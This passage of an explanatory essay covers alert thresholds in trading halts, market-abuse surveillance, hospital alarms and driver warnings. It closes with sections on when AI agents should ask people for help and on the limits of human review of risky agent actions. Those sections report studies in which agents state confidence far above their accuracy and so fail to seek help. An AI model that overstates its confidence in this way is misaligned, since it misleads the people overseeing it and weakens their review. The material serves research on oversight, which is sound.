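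Because the band follows a recent average, it responds more to the speed of a price change than to its total size. If a share falls by 1% a minute, the five-minute average is roughly the price of two and a half minutes ago, so the price stays about 2.5% to 3.5% below the reference and never reaches a 5% band. After half an hour the share has lost about a quarter of its value without a pause. A share that falls by 3% a minute reaches the band within about two minutes. This design is sensible for catching sudden disorder, since bad news can justify a steady fall of 25%, but it makes the bands a poor substitute for a firm's own checks. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 10% in 37 shares, and a move of that size spread over 45 minutes could stay inside the bands.

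### Why the rule pauses trading

When sellers are offering a share at the lower edge of the band, or buyers are bidding at the upper edge, the share enters a "limit state". If traders fill or cancel those orders within 15 seconds, trading continues as normal. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

The 15-second wait filters out brief shortages of buyers, much as the 5-second wait before an airspeed alert filters out gusts. But the cockpit message prompts pilots to investigate while the aircraft keeps flying, whereas the exchange stops trading before people investigate.

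One reason is that nobody could tell within 15 seconds whether a fall came from a typing error, a software fault or real news, and thousands of trades might occur while they tried. No single operator has the necessary information either. The trader who made a mistake, the analyst who has read the news and the fund that wants to buy at the lower price all work for different firms. A pause alerts them all at once and gives each of them time to act. A mistaken pause does limited harm because it is easy to reverse, but an aircraft has no equivalent of a five-minute pause.

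A pause still stops investors from trading and makes it harder for other people to tell what the share is worth. An SEC staff study of the plan's early years found many limit states and pauses in Tier 2 shares, despite their wider bands, and a large proportion of events in both tiers at the start of the day. The data also suggested no reduction in clearly erroneous trades. Early results like these are a reason to keep measuring. The exchanges must publish the LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* quarterly and annually, and the LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* compares the number of limit states and pauses with 2024, broken down by tier, time of day and volatility. Citigroup's 15% limit would probably not have lasted two years under that kind of review.

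### South Korea's record year

Market-wide halts are usually triggered by a fall from the previous day's close, so they also catch slow declines. In South Korea, all trading stops if the main share index, the KOSPI, falls 8% and stays down for more than a minute. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), there are further stages at 15% and 20%. The 8% and 15% stages stop trading for 20 minutes, and the 20% stage closes the market for the day.

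South Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar". If futures on the KOSPI 200, contracts that track 200 large shares, rise or fall by 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in that direction for five minutes. Program trading means computer-driven orders for many shares at once. Individual investors can still place ordinary orders.

Sidecars were rare until 2026, though the KOSPI had 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 43 by 30 July 2026. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 by late September, or about one for every four trading days. On 6 November the exchange halted the whole market for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). Another sidecar followed on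 23 November, the second in two sessions (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

The threshold had not changed since 2001, although the market had become more volatile. A fixed limit that is reached only in emergencies when the market is calm is reached on ordinary bad days when it is volatile. Suppose daily moves follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1.5%, a move of at least 5% in either direction would occur about once in 1,200 days. With a standard deviation of 4%, it would occur about once in five days. If the distribution had heavy tails, such moves would be much more common in the calm market than the first figure suggests, but they would still be more common in the volatile one.

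It is hard to say how many of the 49 were false alarms, because the rule doesn't define the event it is meant to detect. Im points out that the sidecar cannot distinguish a real risk of disruption from a temporary gap between futures and share prices, or from one large program trade. On 28 and 29 July, sidecars were triggered early in the day and the market kept falling until it reached the 8% halt. Critics take this as evidence that the measure no longer works, but no one knows how far prices would have fallen without it, and a five-minute pause was unlikely to reverse a fall with a real cause. Lee quotes the economist Shin Se-don, who considered the fall an inevitable correction in an overheated market.

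Critics also argue that the threshold changes the behaviour it is supposed to monitor. As the market nears a 5% fall, investors who know the threshold may hurry to sell before trading is suspended, and their selling can trigger the suspension. Orders can then build up during the five minutes and arrive together afterwards. This problem doesn't arise with a failing airspeed sensor, which doesn't fail faster because it is close to the alert threshold. In a market, a lower limit could bring forward the falls it was meant to slow.

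Other countries have responded differently to a similar signal. The United States introduced sidecars in 1988 and dropped them in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with price discovery. Hong Kong lets trading in a major share continue for five minutes within a fixed price range after a sharp move. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would under a full halt, so the exchange can set a lower threshold.

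### Alerts for market abuse

Firms also have to look for abuse such as insider dealing (trading on confidential information) and manipulation (for example, placing orders only to mislead others about demand). Their software searches trading records for suspicious patterns, and an analyst reviews each alert and decides whether to report it to the regulator.

The evidence for abusive trades is weaker than for mistyped orders, because abusers try to make their trades look normal. A purchase shortly before a takeover may come from a leak, a good guess or a routine investment plan. Abuse is also rare, so most alerts are likely to be false. The table uses invented figures for a firm with a million trades a day, of which 20 are abusive, and a detector with a d′ of about 3.9.

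| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 1,000 | 200 |
| Abusive trades caught, out of 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Abusive trades missed | 4 | 7 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Raising the threshold cuts the work by almost 80% and makes each alert nearly four times as likely to be true. A manager who looked only at the alerts would see a clear improvement. The three extra missed cases would not appear in any report unless someone else discovered them.

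Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how many alerts the analysts can examine properly. If they can examine only 200 a day, they would reach about 3 of the 16 abusive trades in a randomly ordered list of 1,000, and the higher threshold would be much better. But ranking the alerts by strength and examining the top 200 would give nearly the same result without hiding the rest. Citigroup had a related problem in its order monitoring in 2018. Staff worked through alerts in sequence because the system did not rank them by value or urgency. They missed one about a rejected sale until after the market had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

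Firms have a motive to set these thresholds too high, because they pay the analysts while other investors bear most of the loss from missed abuse. Fines are one way to correct this. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) fined Citigroup's London broker £12.6 million for breaching, among other rules, the part of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation that requires firms to detect and report suspicious orders and trades. The case concerned the firm's delay in fully implementing the requirements, so it does not show what threshold a regulator would accept. The FCA's head of enforcement, Mark Steward, said the failure had affected "the overall detection of market abuse". Because the regulator combines data from many firms, a gap at one firm can hide part of a pattern that spans several.

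A threshold also can't flag trades that are missing from the software's data. In September 2021, Citigroup's internal auditors found that some compliance monitoring of electronic trading used incomplete data. Abuse in the missing data would have triggered no alerts, so it would have looked the same as no abuse.

Surveillance also provides much less feedback than order checks do. Citigroup's trader learned of the mistyped basket within 11 minutes because the losses and positions were visible. An analyst who dismisses a true surveillance alert may never find out and so, like an air traffic controller, may learn little from experience. Firms can get some of this feedback by having a second analyst review a random sample of dismissed alerts, and by lowering the threshold on a small share of trades to see what the usual setting misses. If lowering it on a sample of 1% of trades revealed one extra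 abusive trade a month, the firm would have reason to suspect about 100 a month across all its trading. One month's count would be too small to rely on, but a year of samples would give a useful estimate.

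## Who should choose the threshold, and should it change over time?

A designer can fix an alert threshold in advance, leave it to the operator, or let the system adjust it. The typical weakness of a fixed threshold is that it stays the same when conditions change, as Citigroup's 15% price limit and South Korea's sidecar did when the market changed. A designer may also not know how harmful each kind of error is at a particular site. Operators are more likely to know this, but in experiments they have often set thresholds badly.

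### How well do people set a threshold?

In 1998 Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen compared people who adjusted a warning threshold themselves with people whose computer kept it at the best setting. According to Botzer and colleagues, the two groups performed almost equally well, although those who adjusted the threshold themselves moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

Botzer and colleagues then tested what information helps people choose a threshold. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students acted as quality inspectors in a simulated factory. For each product, a system measured the density of the raw material and showed a red light if the density was above the threshold and a green light otherwise. The light was the only evidence about that product. Students decided whether to make the product, then saw whether they had been right and how many points they had lost.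 They could move the threshold after every 10 products.

All the students knew what share of the products was faulty (15% or 85%) and the penalty for each kind of error (50 points for one and 120 for the other). One group had no further information. A second group also saw the hit rate and false alarm rate for each threshold they considered. A third group instead saw the predictive values, meaning how often a red or green light would be correct.

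Students in all three groups set thresholds that were off the optimum. Those who saw predictive values came closest and lost 8.7 points per product on average, compared with 9.9 for those who saw hit and false alarm rates and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between the best and worst groups was statistically significant. The system's d′ was about 2.5, so a student who used the best thresholds and always followed the light would have lost about 5 points. Students overruled the light 5 to 10% of the time, which accounted for part of the excess loss.

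The table shows the average settings as criteria, where a higher number means fewer alerts.

| Faulty products | More costly error | Best criterion | Chosen with predictive values | Chosen with hit and false alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 15% | False alarm | 13.6 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 85% | Miss | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 85% | False alarm | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.96 |

Students who saw predictive values moved the threshold by about the right amount when the share of faulty products changed, but they hardly reacted to the penalties. Students who saw hit and false alarm rates reacted too weakly to both the share of faulty products and the penalties.

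A second experiment, with 57 students, confirmed this. The best criterion was 5.6 for the original batch. Botzer and colleagues then changed either the share of faulty products or the penalties, and each change lowered the best criterion to about 0.4. Students given predictive values chose 3.7 for the original batch. They chose 0.2 when the share of faulty products changed, but 1.5 when the penalties changed.

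Moderate errors in setting the threshold do little harm, which may explain why Lehto's participants did so well. In the first row of the table, the best criterion gives a loss of 5.6 points per product. Setting the criterion at 1 or 5.6 raises the loss to only about 6.4 points. Setting it at 0.07, which would suit a batch with many more faulty products, raises the loss to 18 points.

When the researchers asked students how they had chosen, many said they had aimed for about 95% confidence in one kind of result and 85% in the other. This works acceptably when faults are common, but could fail badly when they are rare. Suppose 1 product in 1,000 is faulty, a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and d′ is again 2.5. The best threshold catches 63% of the faults, and only 4% of its alerts are true. A person who set the threshold so that 80% of alerts were true would catch about 4% of the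 faults.

Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds from a formula and setting them automatically wherever possible. Their participants were students who had taken statistics courses, so 95% may have seemed a natural target to them, and experienced operators might choose a different one.

### Why operators rarely learn the best setting

Practice may not correct these errors. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) identify two obstacles to finding the right setting: people react strongly to false alarms, and the information they need is difficult to collect.

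The second obstacle can be serious. Suppose an operator checks 100 cases a day and 1 case in 1,000 contains an event. A low threshold gives 5 false alarms a day and misses 10% of events, while a higher one gives 2 and misses 20%. After a week, the operator has had about 35 false alarms with the low threshold or 14 with the higher one, so the benefit of the higher one is obvious. But events occur only once every 10 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in misses, the operator would need about 200 events at each setting, which would take more than ten years in total.

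Even this assumes that operators eventually hear about every miss. Those who don't will tend to raise the threshold if they judge by what they see. They may also fail to notice that a setting doesn't suit them, as Gadala and colleagues' spell-checker users did.

A manufacturer with 1,000 such sites would see the same 400 events in four days if the sites recorded their misses and shared the data. This is a strong argument for letting designers choose the threshold. But designers are biased too, because they usually set thresholds low to avoid misses (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019, *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*), and the resulting false alarms can reduce compliance.

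In Wiczorek and Zirk's simulated computer security task, people who could choose their threshold trusted the warnings more, complied with them more often and performed better than people with a fixed low threshold. They also reported a lower workload. Most of them preferred high thresholds, and people who took more financial risks chose higher ones.

The benefit may have come from the higher thresholds, from having a choice, or from both. A third group with the same high thresholds but no choice would have helped separate these effects. The link with risk-taking is a concern when other people bear the consequences of a miss. For example, a patient's alarm limits should not depend on how willing the nurse is to take risks.

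Operators can still make their own adjustments when a threshold is fixed. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?* compares 4,222 operations before and after a hospital made its alarms for low blood pressure sound earlier. On average, patients had low blood pressure for the same share of readings as before, but it became more common in procedures where it was already common. The researchers suggest that anaesthetists may have switched off an alarm that now sounded too often. They did not observe this directly, but a designer who makes an alarm sound earlier should check whether it is still on a month later.

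Hospitals can also give the decision to a team. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends that a team from several disciplines choose the alarm settings for each unit, based on its patients and how its staff work. Staff can then customise the settings for individual patients. A team can examine more records than one nurse and knows more about the ward than the manufacturer does.

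### Thresholds that follow recent readings

A system can also adjust its threshold automatically, most simply by scaling it to recent variation. The internet company Cloudflare alerts customers to surges in security events on their websites. According to its *Introducing thresholds in Security Event Alerting*, an alert requires a count above 200 that is also at least 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. A busy site can therefore have a higher threshold than a quiet one, and the fixed minimum prevents alerts about tiny surges on quiet sites.

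Such a rule can miss a slow change if it calculates the mean from recent readings. Suppose a site normally has 200 events per interval, with a standard deviation of 20, and the system uses the last 48 intervals as its baseline. An alert initially requires 270 events. If an attack raises the count by 2 every interval, the count doubles after 100 intervals. But the mean rises too, and the trend increases the standard deviation. The count therefore stays about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and will probably never trigger an alert.

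A large surge can also hide the next one. After a single interval with 1,000 events, the standard deviation in this example rises from 20 to about 116, and the threshold rises from 270 to more than 620. A second surge of 600 events would not trigger an alert until the first had left the baseline.

Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The baseline can exclude intervals that triggered an alert, and the system can also alert whenever the count reaches a fixed upper limit, such as 400 events, however gradually it rose. Someone still has to choose and review that limit, so scaling reduces the need for human judgment but doesn't remove it.

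### Thresholds that follow the context

Some readings are dangerous only in certain circumstances. Too much oxygen can damage the eyes of premature babies, so monitors in neonatal units often sound an alarm when oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, goes above 95%. But a baby breathing ordinary air cannot get too much oxygen, and a high reading is reassuring. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, the vast majority of readings outside the limits were above 95%. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* therefore recommends an upper limit only for babies on extra oxygen.

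This removes nuisance alerts without making the monitor less likely to detect harm, as long as the monitor has the right information. If a nurse starts giving a baby oxygen and nobody updates the monitor, it will have no upper limit when the baby needs one. Linking the monitor to the oxygen supply would be safer than relying on staff to remember. If the link fails, the monitor should default to the limits for a baby on oxygen, because an unnecessary alarm is less harmful than a missing one.

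Researchers are also trying to use more of the patient's history. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* describes a project to build AI software that suggests alarm thresholds for each patient from monitoring data, alarm logs and medical records. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a simpler "alarm advisor", which shows a message when staff repeatedly silence the same alarm for a patient. The nurse then decides whether to change the limit. This keeps a person responsible for each change, but repeated silencing shows only that an alarm is annoying. It can also happen when a patient is slowly getting worse.

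### Thresholds that follow the operator

A system can also adapt to how busy or attentive the operator is. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center cites a study of 100 cars in which the driver was attentive in only 1 of 14 collisions with a vehicle ahead. A car that monitors the driver's attention could therefore warn distracted drivers earlier and spare attentive ones most of the false alarms.

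When the threshold adapts to the driver, the absence of a warning becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the car warns of 95% of dangers in time when it classes the driver as distracted, but only 60% when it classes the driver as attentive. If it mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one, a danger is eight times as likely to go without a timely warning, and the driver has no way of knowing that the car has made this mistake.

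Telling drivers how the system works may not solve this. Reinmüller (2019), in *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance*, studied collision warnings that changed their timing or form when drivers were distracted. Drivers generally accepted these warnings, which could potentially offset some effects of distraction. But drivers who knew about the adaptation came to depend on it, and performed clearly worse when the extra support was missing. Just expecting to use such a system could impair driving.

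Adapting the threshold to workload has a similar drawback. Interrupting a busy operator does more harm, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but a busy operator is also more likely to overlook a problem. A system that raises its threshold whenever the operator is busy may hold back the most alerts during an emergency.

### Waiting before the alert

A delay before alerting can remove many alerts without changing the limit, as the 5-second wait for the 737's airspeed message does. *Understanding the “alarm problem” associated with continuous physiologic monitoring* (McGrath, Perreard and colleagues, 2022) used more than 150,000 hours of readings from ordinary hospital wards to estimate how many alarms different settings would produce. Depending on the limit, 59 to 65% of low-oxygen alarms lasted less than 15 seconds.

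| Alarm when oxygen saturation falls to | Alarm when pulse leaves the range | Delay | Alarms per patient per monitored day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60–120 | None | 320.6 |
| 88% | 50–140 | None | 83.0 |
| 80% | 50–140 | 15 seconds | 4.2 |

A longer delay and a more extreme limit both reduce alarms. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* predicts 4.8 low-oxygen alarms per patient per day with a limit of 85% and a 20-second delay. Doubling the delay reduces this to 2.7, and lowering the limit to 83% reduces it to 1.9. But the longer delay misses deep drops that end quickly, and the lower limit misses shallow drops no matter how long they last.

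A delay that depends on the size of the drop avoids some of this trade-off. *Towards a Quieter ICU* (van Kekem, 2025) describes "smart" delays that tolerate small deviations for longer than large ones. For example, a monitor could wait 30 seconds before sounding an alarm if saturation is 2 points below the limit, but only 6 seconds if it is 10 points below.

### Fewer alarms in a neonatal unit

Alarm counts don't show whether patients come to harm, so Kalden, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *The Physiological Effects of an Adjusted Alarm Architecture*, also measured the condition of babies in an eight-bed neonatal intensive care unit in Rotterdam. During a three-month trial, nurses received alarms on handheld devices. Software delayed many of the less urgent alarms by about three minutes and removed others.

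| Type of alarm | Generated by monitors | Sent to nurses' devices | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (critical) | 38,970 | 37,051 | 5% |
| Yellow (warning) | 269,942 | 12,177 | 95% |
| Blue (mostly technical) | 29,115 | 1,031 | 96% |
| Unclassified | 11,713 | 6,302 | 46% |
| Total | 349,740 | 56,561 | 84% |

The monitors had generated almost the same number of alarms, 352,313, during an earlier three-month period without the devices. Kalden and colleagues compared the 47 babies in the trial with the 54 in the earlier period. They found no significant difference in how often oxygen saturation or heart rate fell to critical levels, or in the length and depth of milder drops.

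The results are encouraging, but nurses may still have missed something. The study did not measure how they responded to individual alarms. Nurses could still see the bedside monitors and hear the original alarms from the central station, so they did not depend on the devices. The software passed on nearly all red alarms immediately, so the trial mainly tested delays to less urgent ones. With about 50 babies in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small increase in rare events.

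Of the 12 nurses who answered a survey, 11 felt they were missing important alarms on the device, and only 4 would have dared to work in single-patient rooms with those settings. Some said there were still too many alarms to keep checking. Kalden and colleagues recommend repeating the test in single rooms, where nurses cannot see or hear the original alarms.

A randomised trial with 21 newborns, *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, had similar results. Looser settings cut oxygen alarms from a median of 5.2 to 1.6 an hour. The time babies spent at extreme oxygen levels did not differ significantly, but 11 of the 14 long episodes of excess oxygen occurred with the looser settings. Because a machine was adjusting the babies' oxygen, they may have depended less on a nurse's response than other patients would.

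### Graded and grouped alerts

An alert can also show the operator how strong the evidence is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such "likelihood alarms" in 1988. In an earlier example, a detector with a low threshold caught 84 of 100 events and gave 227 alerts, 37% of them true. Adding a second, higher threshold divides the same alerts into two levels by strength of evidence.

| | True alerts | False alarms | Share that are true |
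|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alert | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Weak alert | 34 | 123 | 22% |

The operator can respond to strong alerts immediately and check weak ones when there is time. But if the operator starts ignoring weak alerts, the system works as if it had only the higher threshold, and half the events go unnoticed. Extra levels also take effort to interpret, and the three-level alert gave Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots no overall benefit. Graded alerts probably help most when operators cannot easily check an alert themselves.

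Grouping related alerts into one reduces interruptions without losing evidence, and would have helped with the 711 warnings on the Citigroup trader's screen. A stricter method is to alert only when several signs occur together. *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms* reports that, in data from patients monitored at home, rules using mostly combinations of vital signs produced 70 to 91% fewer periods with an alarm than separate rules did. Unlike grouping, this method raises the threshold for any problem that affects only one vital sign, so a designer should keep a separate alert for extreme values of each.

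## When should an AI agent stop and ask a person?

An AI agent has to decide when to ask for help with work it is doing itself, whereas an airspeed alert system monitors an aircraft that somebody else is flying. An agent building a sales report, for example, may not know which time zone defines a business day. To decide whether to ask, it has to estimate its own chance of failing, and whatever makes it fail may also distort that estimate. Its tasks vary too widely for anyone to measure a normal range in advance, as engineers do with two healthy sensors. Asking can also hold up the job until somebody answers.

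### A rule for asking

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a rule for an agent that can hand its task to a more reliable helper. Suppose the task takes T steps, each step costs k, and the agent has reached step t. The agent's belief, b, is its estimate of the chance that it will get the right answer alone. A wrong answer causes a loss of L. The helper is right with probability q, and asking costs g.

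Finishing alone costs (T − t) × k for the remaining steps, plus an expected loss of (1 − b) × L. Asking costs g, plus an expected loss of (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when

b < q − g/L + (T − t) × k/L

The right-hand side is a cut-off for the chance of success. With a higher cut-off, the agent asks more often, so a higher cut-off corresponds to a lower alert threshold.

Shaikh's simulation uses values equivalent to losing $100 for a wrong answer, paying $15 to ask a helper who is right 90% of the time, and paying 20 cents for each of 40 steps. At step 1, the cut-off for asking is 90% − 15% + 7.8%, or 82.8%, where 7.8% is the cost of the 39 remaining steps as a share of the $100 loss. By the last step, no further steps remain and the cut-off has fallen to 75%.

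An agent with a belief of 80% should therefore ask at step 1, because asking would cost $25 ($15 plus $10), while finishing alone would cost $27.80 ($7.80 for the remaining steps plus $20 in expected errors). At step 30, only $2 of work remains, so finishing alone would cost $22 and the agent should carry on.

An agent with the same belief may need to ask in one task but not in another. If an error would cost only $10, the cut-off at step 1 is 18%, and by the last step asking is never worthwhile. If an error would cost $10,000, the cut-off is about 90% throughout. Even for larger losses, it stays close to the helper's own reliability, because asking someone who is no more likely to be right would help little. Like D in the earlier operator model, the difference q − b is the improvement that an alert makes possible.

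### Why the simple rule asks too early

The formula ignores the option of asking later. Shaikh accounts for that option with dynamic programming, which the designers of ACAS X also used for collision alerts. Working alone, the simulated agent would get 60% of its tasks right, and each step gives it some evidence of whether it is succeeding. The last column shows the total cost of work, questions and errors, again counting $100 per error.

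| Policy | Tasks handed over | Correct answers | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 60% | $47.90 |
| Always ask | 100% | 90% | $24.90 |
| Simple rule | 68% | 93% | $19.50 |
| Best timing | 40% | 96% | $15.10 |

The simple rule handed over 62% of the tasks at the first step, when the agent had almost no evidence about how it was doing. With the best timing, the agent asks when its chance of success falls below a cut-off, which is 2% to 8% until the last step and 75% at the last step. Another step costs 20 cents and provides more evidence, so the agent should keep working unless it is almost certain to fail. If each step cost $2, the best policy would be to ask almost immediately.

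The results above 90% are partly an artefact, because the simulated helper is right 90% of the time even on the hardest tasks. A real helper would be right less often on those tasks.

Waiting is also safe in this model because only a wrong final answer does harm. But an agent can do harm halfway through its task, for example by deleting a customer database. It should therefore apply the test for the last step before any irreversible action, with L as the loss from that action.

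### When the helper is a person

Shaikh's helper is a stronger AI model. In a small test on 257 programming tasks, one model solved 62% and a larger version solved 81%, but the larger one solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. A designer who set q at 81% would therefore overestimate how much help the agent gets when it needs help. With the other values used above, the designer would set the cut-off at the last step at 66% instead of 41%.

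The test used a fixed cut-off, so it did not measure the best time to hand over. The smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through each one. This raised accuracy to 75% with about as much computation as the smaller model used alone, because the smaller model stopped working on answers that were likely to be wrong.

The comparison between finishing and asking also applies when the helper is a person, and so does the warning about q. A person who reviews only the agent's hardest cases will be right less often than on a normal day's work. A person's reliability can also change. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how checking skill fades when automation does the routine work.

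The time needed to get an answer is harder to estimate when the agent asks a person. Another model can answer within seconds, while a person may be in a meeting and then has to read what the agent has done so far. But people know some things that no stronger model can work out. If an agent is building a checkout page and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, the shop's owner can decide. For such questions, q is close to 100%, and the agent should assign its own guess a low probability of being right.

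### Can agents tell when they are likely to fail?

The rule works only if the agent's belief is roughly accurate. Shaikh shows that, at the simple rule's cut-off, errors in the belief increase the cost of a decision by at most the loss, L, times the average size of the errors. If L is $100 and beliefs are off by 10 percentage points on average, the errors can waste up to $10 per task.

Overconfidence is particularly harmful because an overconfident agent asks fewer of the questions that would reveal the problem. In another of Shaikh's simulations, an increasing share of the tasks that would fail gave the same signals as successful ones. When that share reached 30%, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the agent asked for help on 37% of tasks instead of 47%.

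Real agents can be badly overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. In the example above, such an agent would be just over the 75% cut-off at the last step, so it would not ask. Finishing alone would lose $78 on average, while asking would cost $25.

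Models also differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions they had to research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time, but its stated confidence was about 98%. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly too high when the evidence was buried among other material.

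A better model is not necessarily better at estimating how likely it is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The most accurate model did not have the most accurate confidence, and newer models were not always better than older ones. An organisation that upgrades its agent should therefore measure how accurate the new model's confidence is before keeping the old cut-off.

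Consistent overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If a model's stated confidence is 98% but it is right 82% of the time, the system can treat 98% as 82%. But no correction can help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, because any cut-off will flag both at the same rate, as with a detector whose d′ is zero. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that five of six leading models were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, or more so, on a task about judging an author's age. This was a single unusual task, so confidence may still be useful elsewhere, but the result shows why a designer has to test it on the agent's actual work.

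Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate confidence estimates by telling the model to look for bugs in the work rather than review it. Estimates made before the task also tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. An agent could therefore make its first estimate before it starts.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence at each step should reflect how likely the whole task is to succeed. A long task has many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step is correct, and a series of reasonable steps can still end in failure.

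Another approach is to measure signals inside the model. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the internal activity of three small open models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. These predictions were better than ones based on the models' output. But a company that rents a model over the internet often can't see these signals.

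A designer can also require the agent to ask before certain actions, such as irreversible ones, however confident it is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that always asked before these would therefore ask only about 8 times in 1,000 actions. The estimate comes from a model that was given each action in isolation, so it may leave out some actions whose consequences appeared later.

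### Many agents, one person

One person can now supervise several agents, so one agent's question can delay the answer to another's. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search old records for it or work on other parts of its task, and can also send the person a question. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question per period.

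An agent with no other work left needs two thresholds, both counted in failed searches: one for when to ask a person, and one for when to stop searching while it waits for the answer.

In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, so the first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not there, so the next search's chance of success falls to 21%, then 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%.

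Suppose the penalties are 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay and 1 for the person's time to answer, and the person is available in half of all periods. A successful search while the question is waiting saves the person's time to answer and an average delay of two periods, a total penalty of 3. Searching is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%. The chance falls below this after five failures, so the agent should then stop searching. The threshold for asking depends on the penalty for notifying the person.

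| Cost of notifying the person | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

An AI agent should ask a person immediately if the notification would cause little disruption, then keep searching while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If the notification would be very disruptive, the agent should search longer before asking than it would if a question were already waiting.

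An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time away from the work. In another example, adding one period of other work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor way to judge it.

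When several agents are waiting for a person's help, the best order in which to answer them depends on all their questions. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its own answer, while agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. The person should answer A first. If agent C joins with a question that only the person can answer, the person should answer B first, because A will probably solve its own problem in the meantime, which leaves the person free to help C.

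Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its costs were on average 18% lower than those of a policy that always asked, and 29% lower than those of one that searched once before asking. They were only about 1% lower than those of a policy that timed each agent's questions well but ignored the other agents. That difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so coordination matters most for people who supervise many agents.

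The researchers also had AI agents carry out purchasing tasks under these policies. When searches were expensive, coordination saved 11% compared with ignoring the other agents if the person was available a quarter of the time, but nothing if the person was always available. Each condition had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely. The agents made no mistakes in reading the records. The model also assumes that the person's answers are always right, however many questions they have already answered.

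### A reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) studies coding agents that need approval for risky actions, and drops the assumption that the reviewer never tires. Turan collected 125 possible actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. An AI model and some fixed rules gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest proceeded.

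The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action (any action labelled as needing approval or blocking) until they reach their capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
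|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The fewest dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw 64 to 72% of actions. Sending fewer let more dangerous actions past the risk score without review, and sending more made the reviewer tired. The operator in the earlier alert budget example could examine only a fixed number of alerts, but a tired reviewer here keeps approving actions, so the system appears to have more oversight than it does.

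Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The finding that some middle share is best follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The curve also leaves out recovery, so a reviewer who takes a break is treated as just as tired afterward.

The review rates that worked best in the test would not suit ordinary work either. Because 66% of the actions there were dangerous, even a perfect risk score would have sent that share to the reviewer. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, a reviewer who saw 64% of all actions would spend nearly all their time on safe ones.

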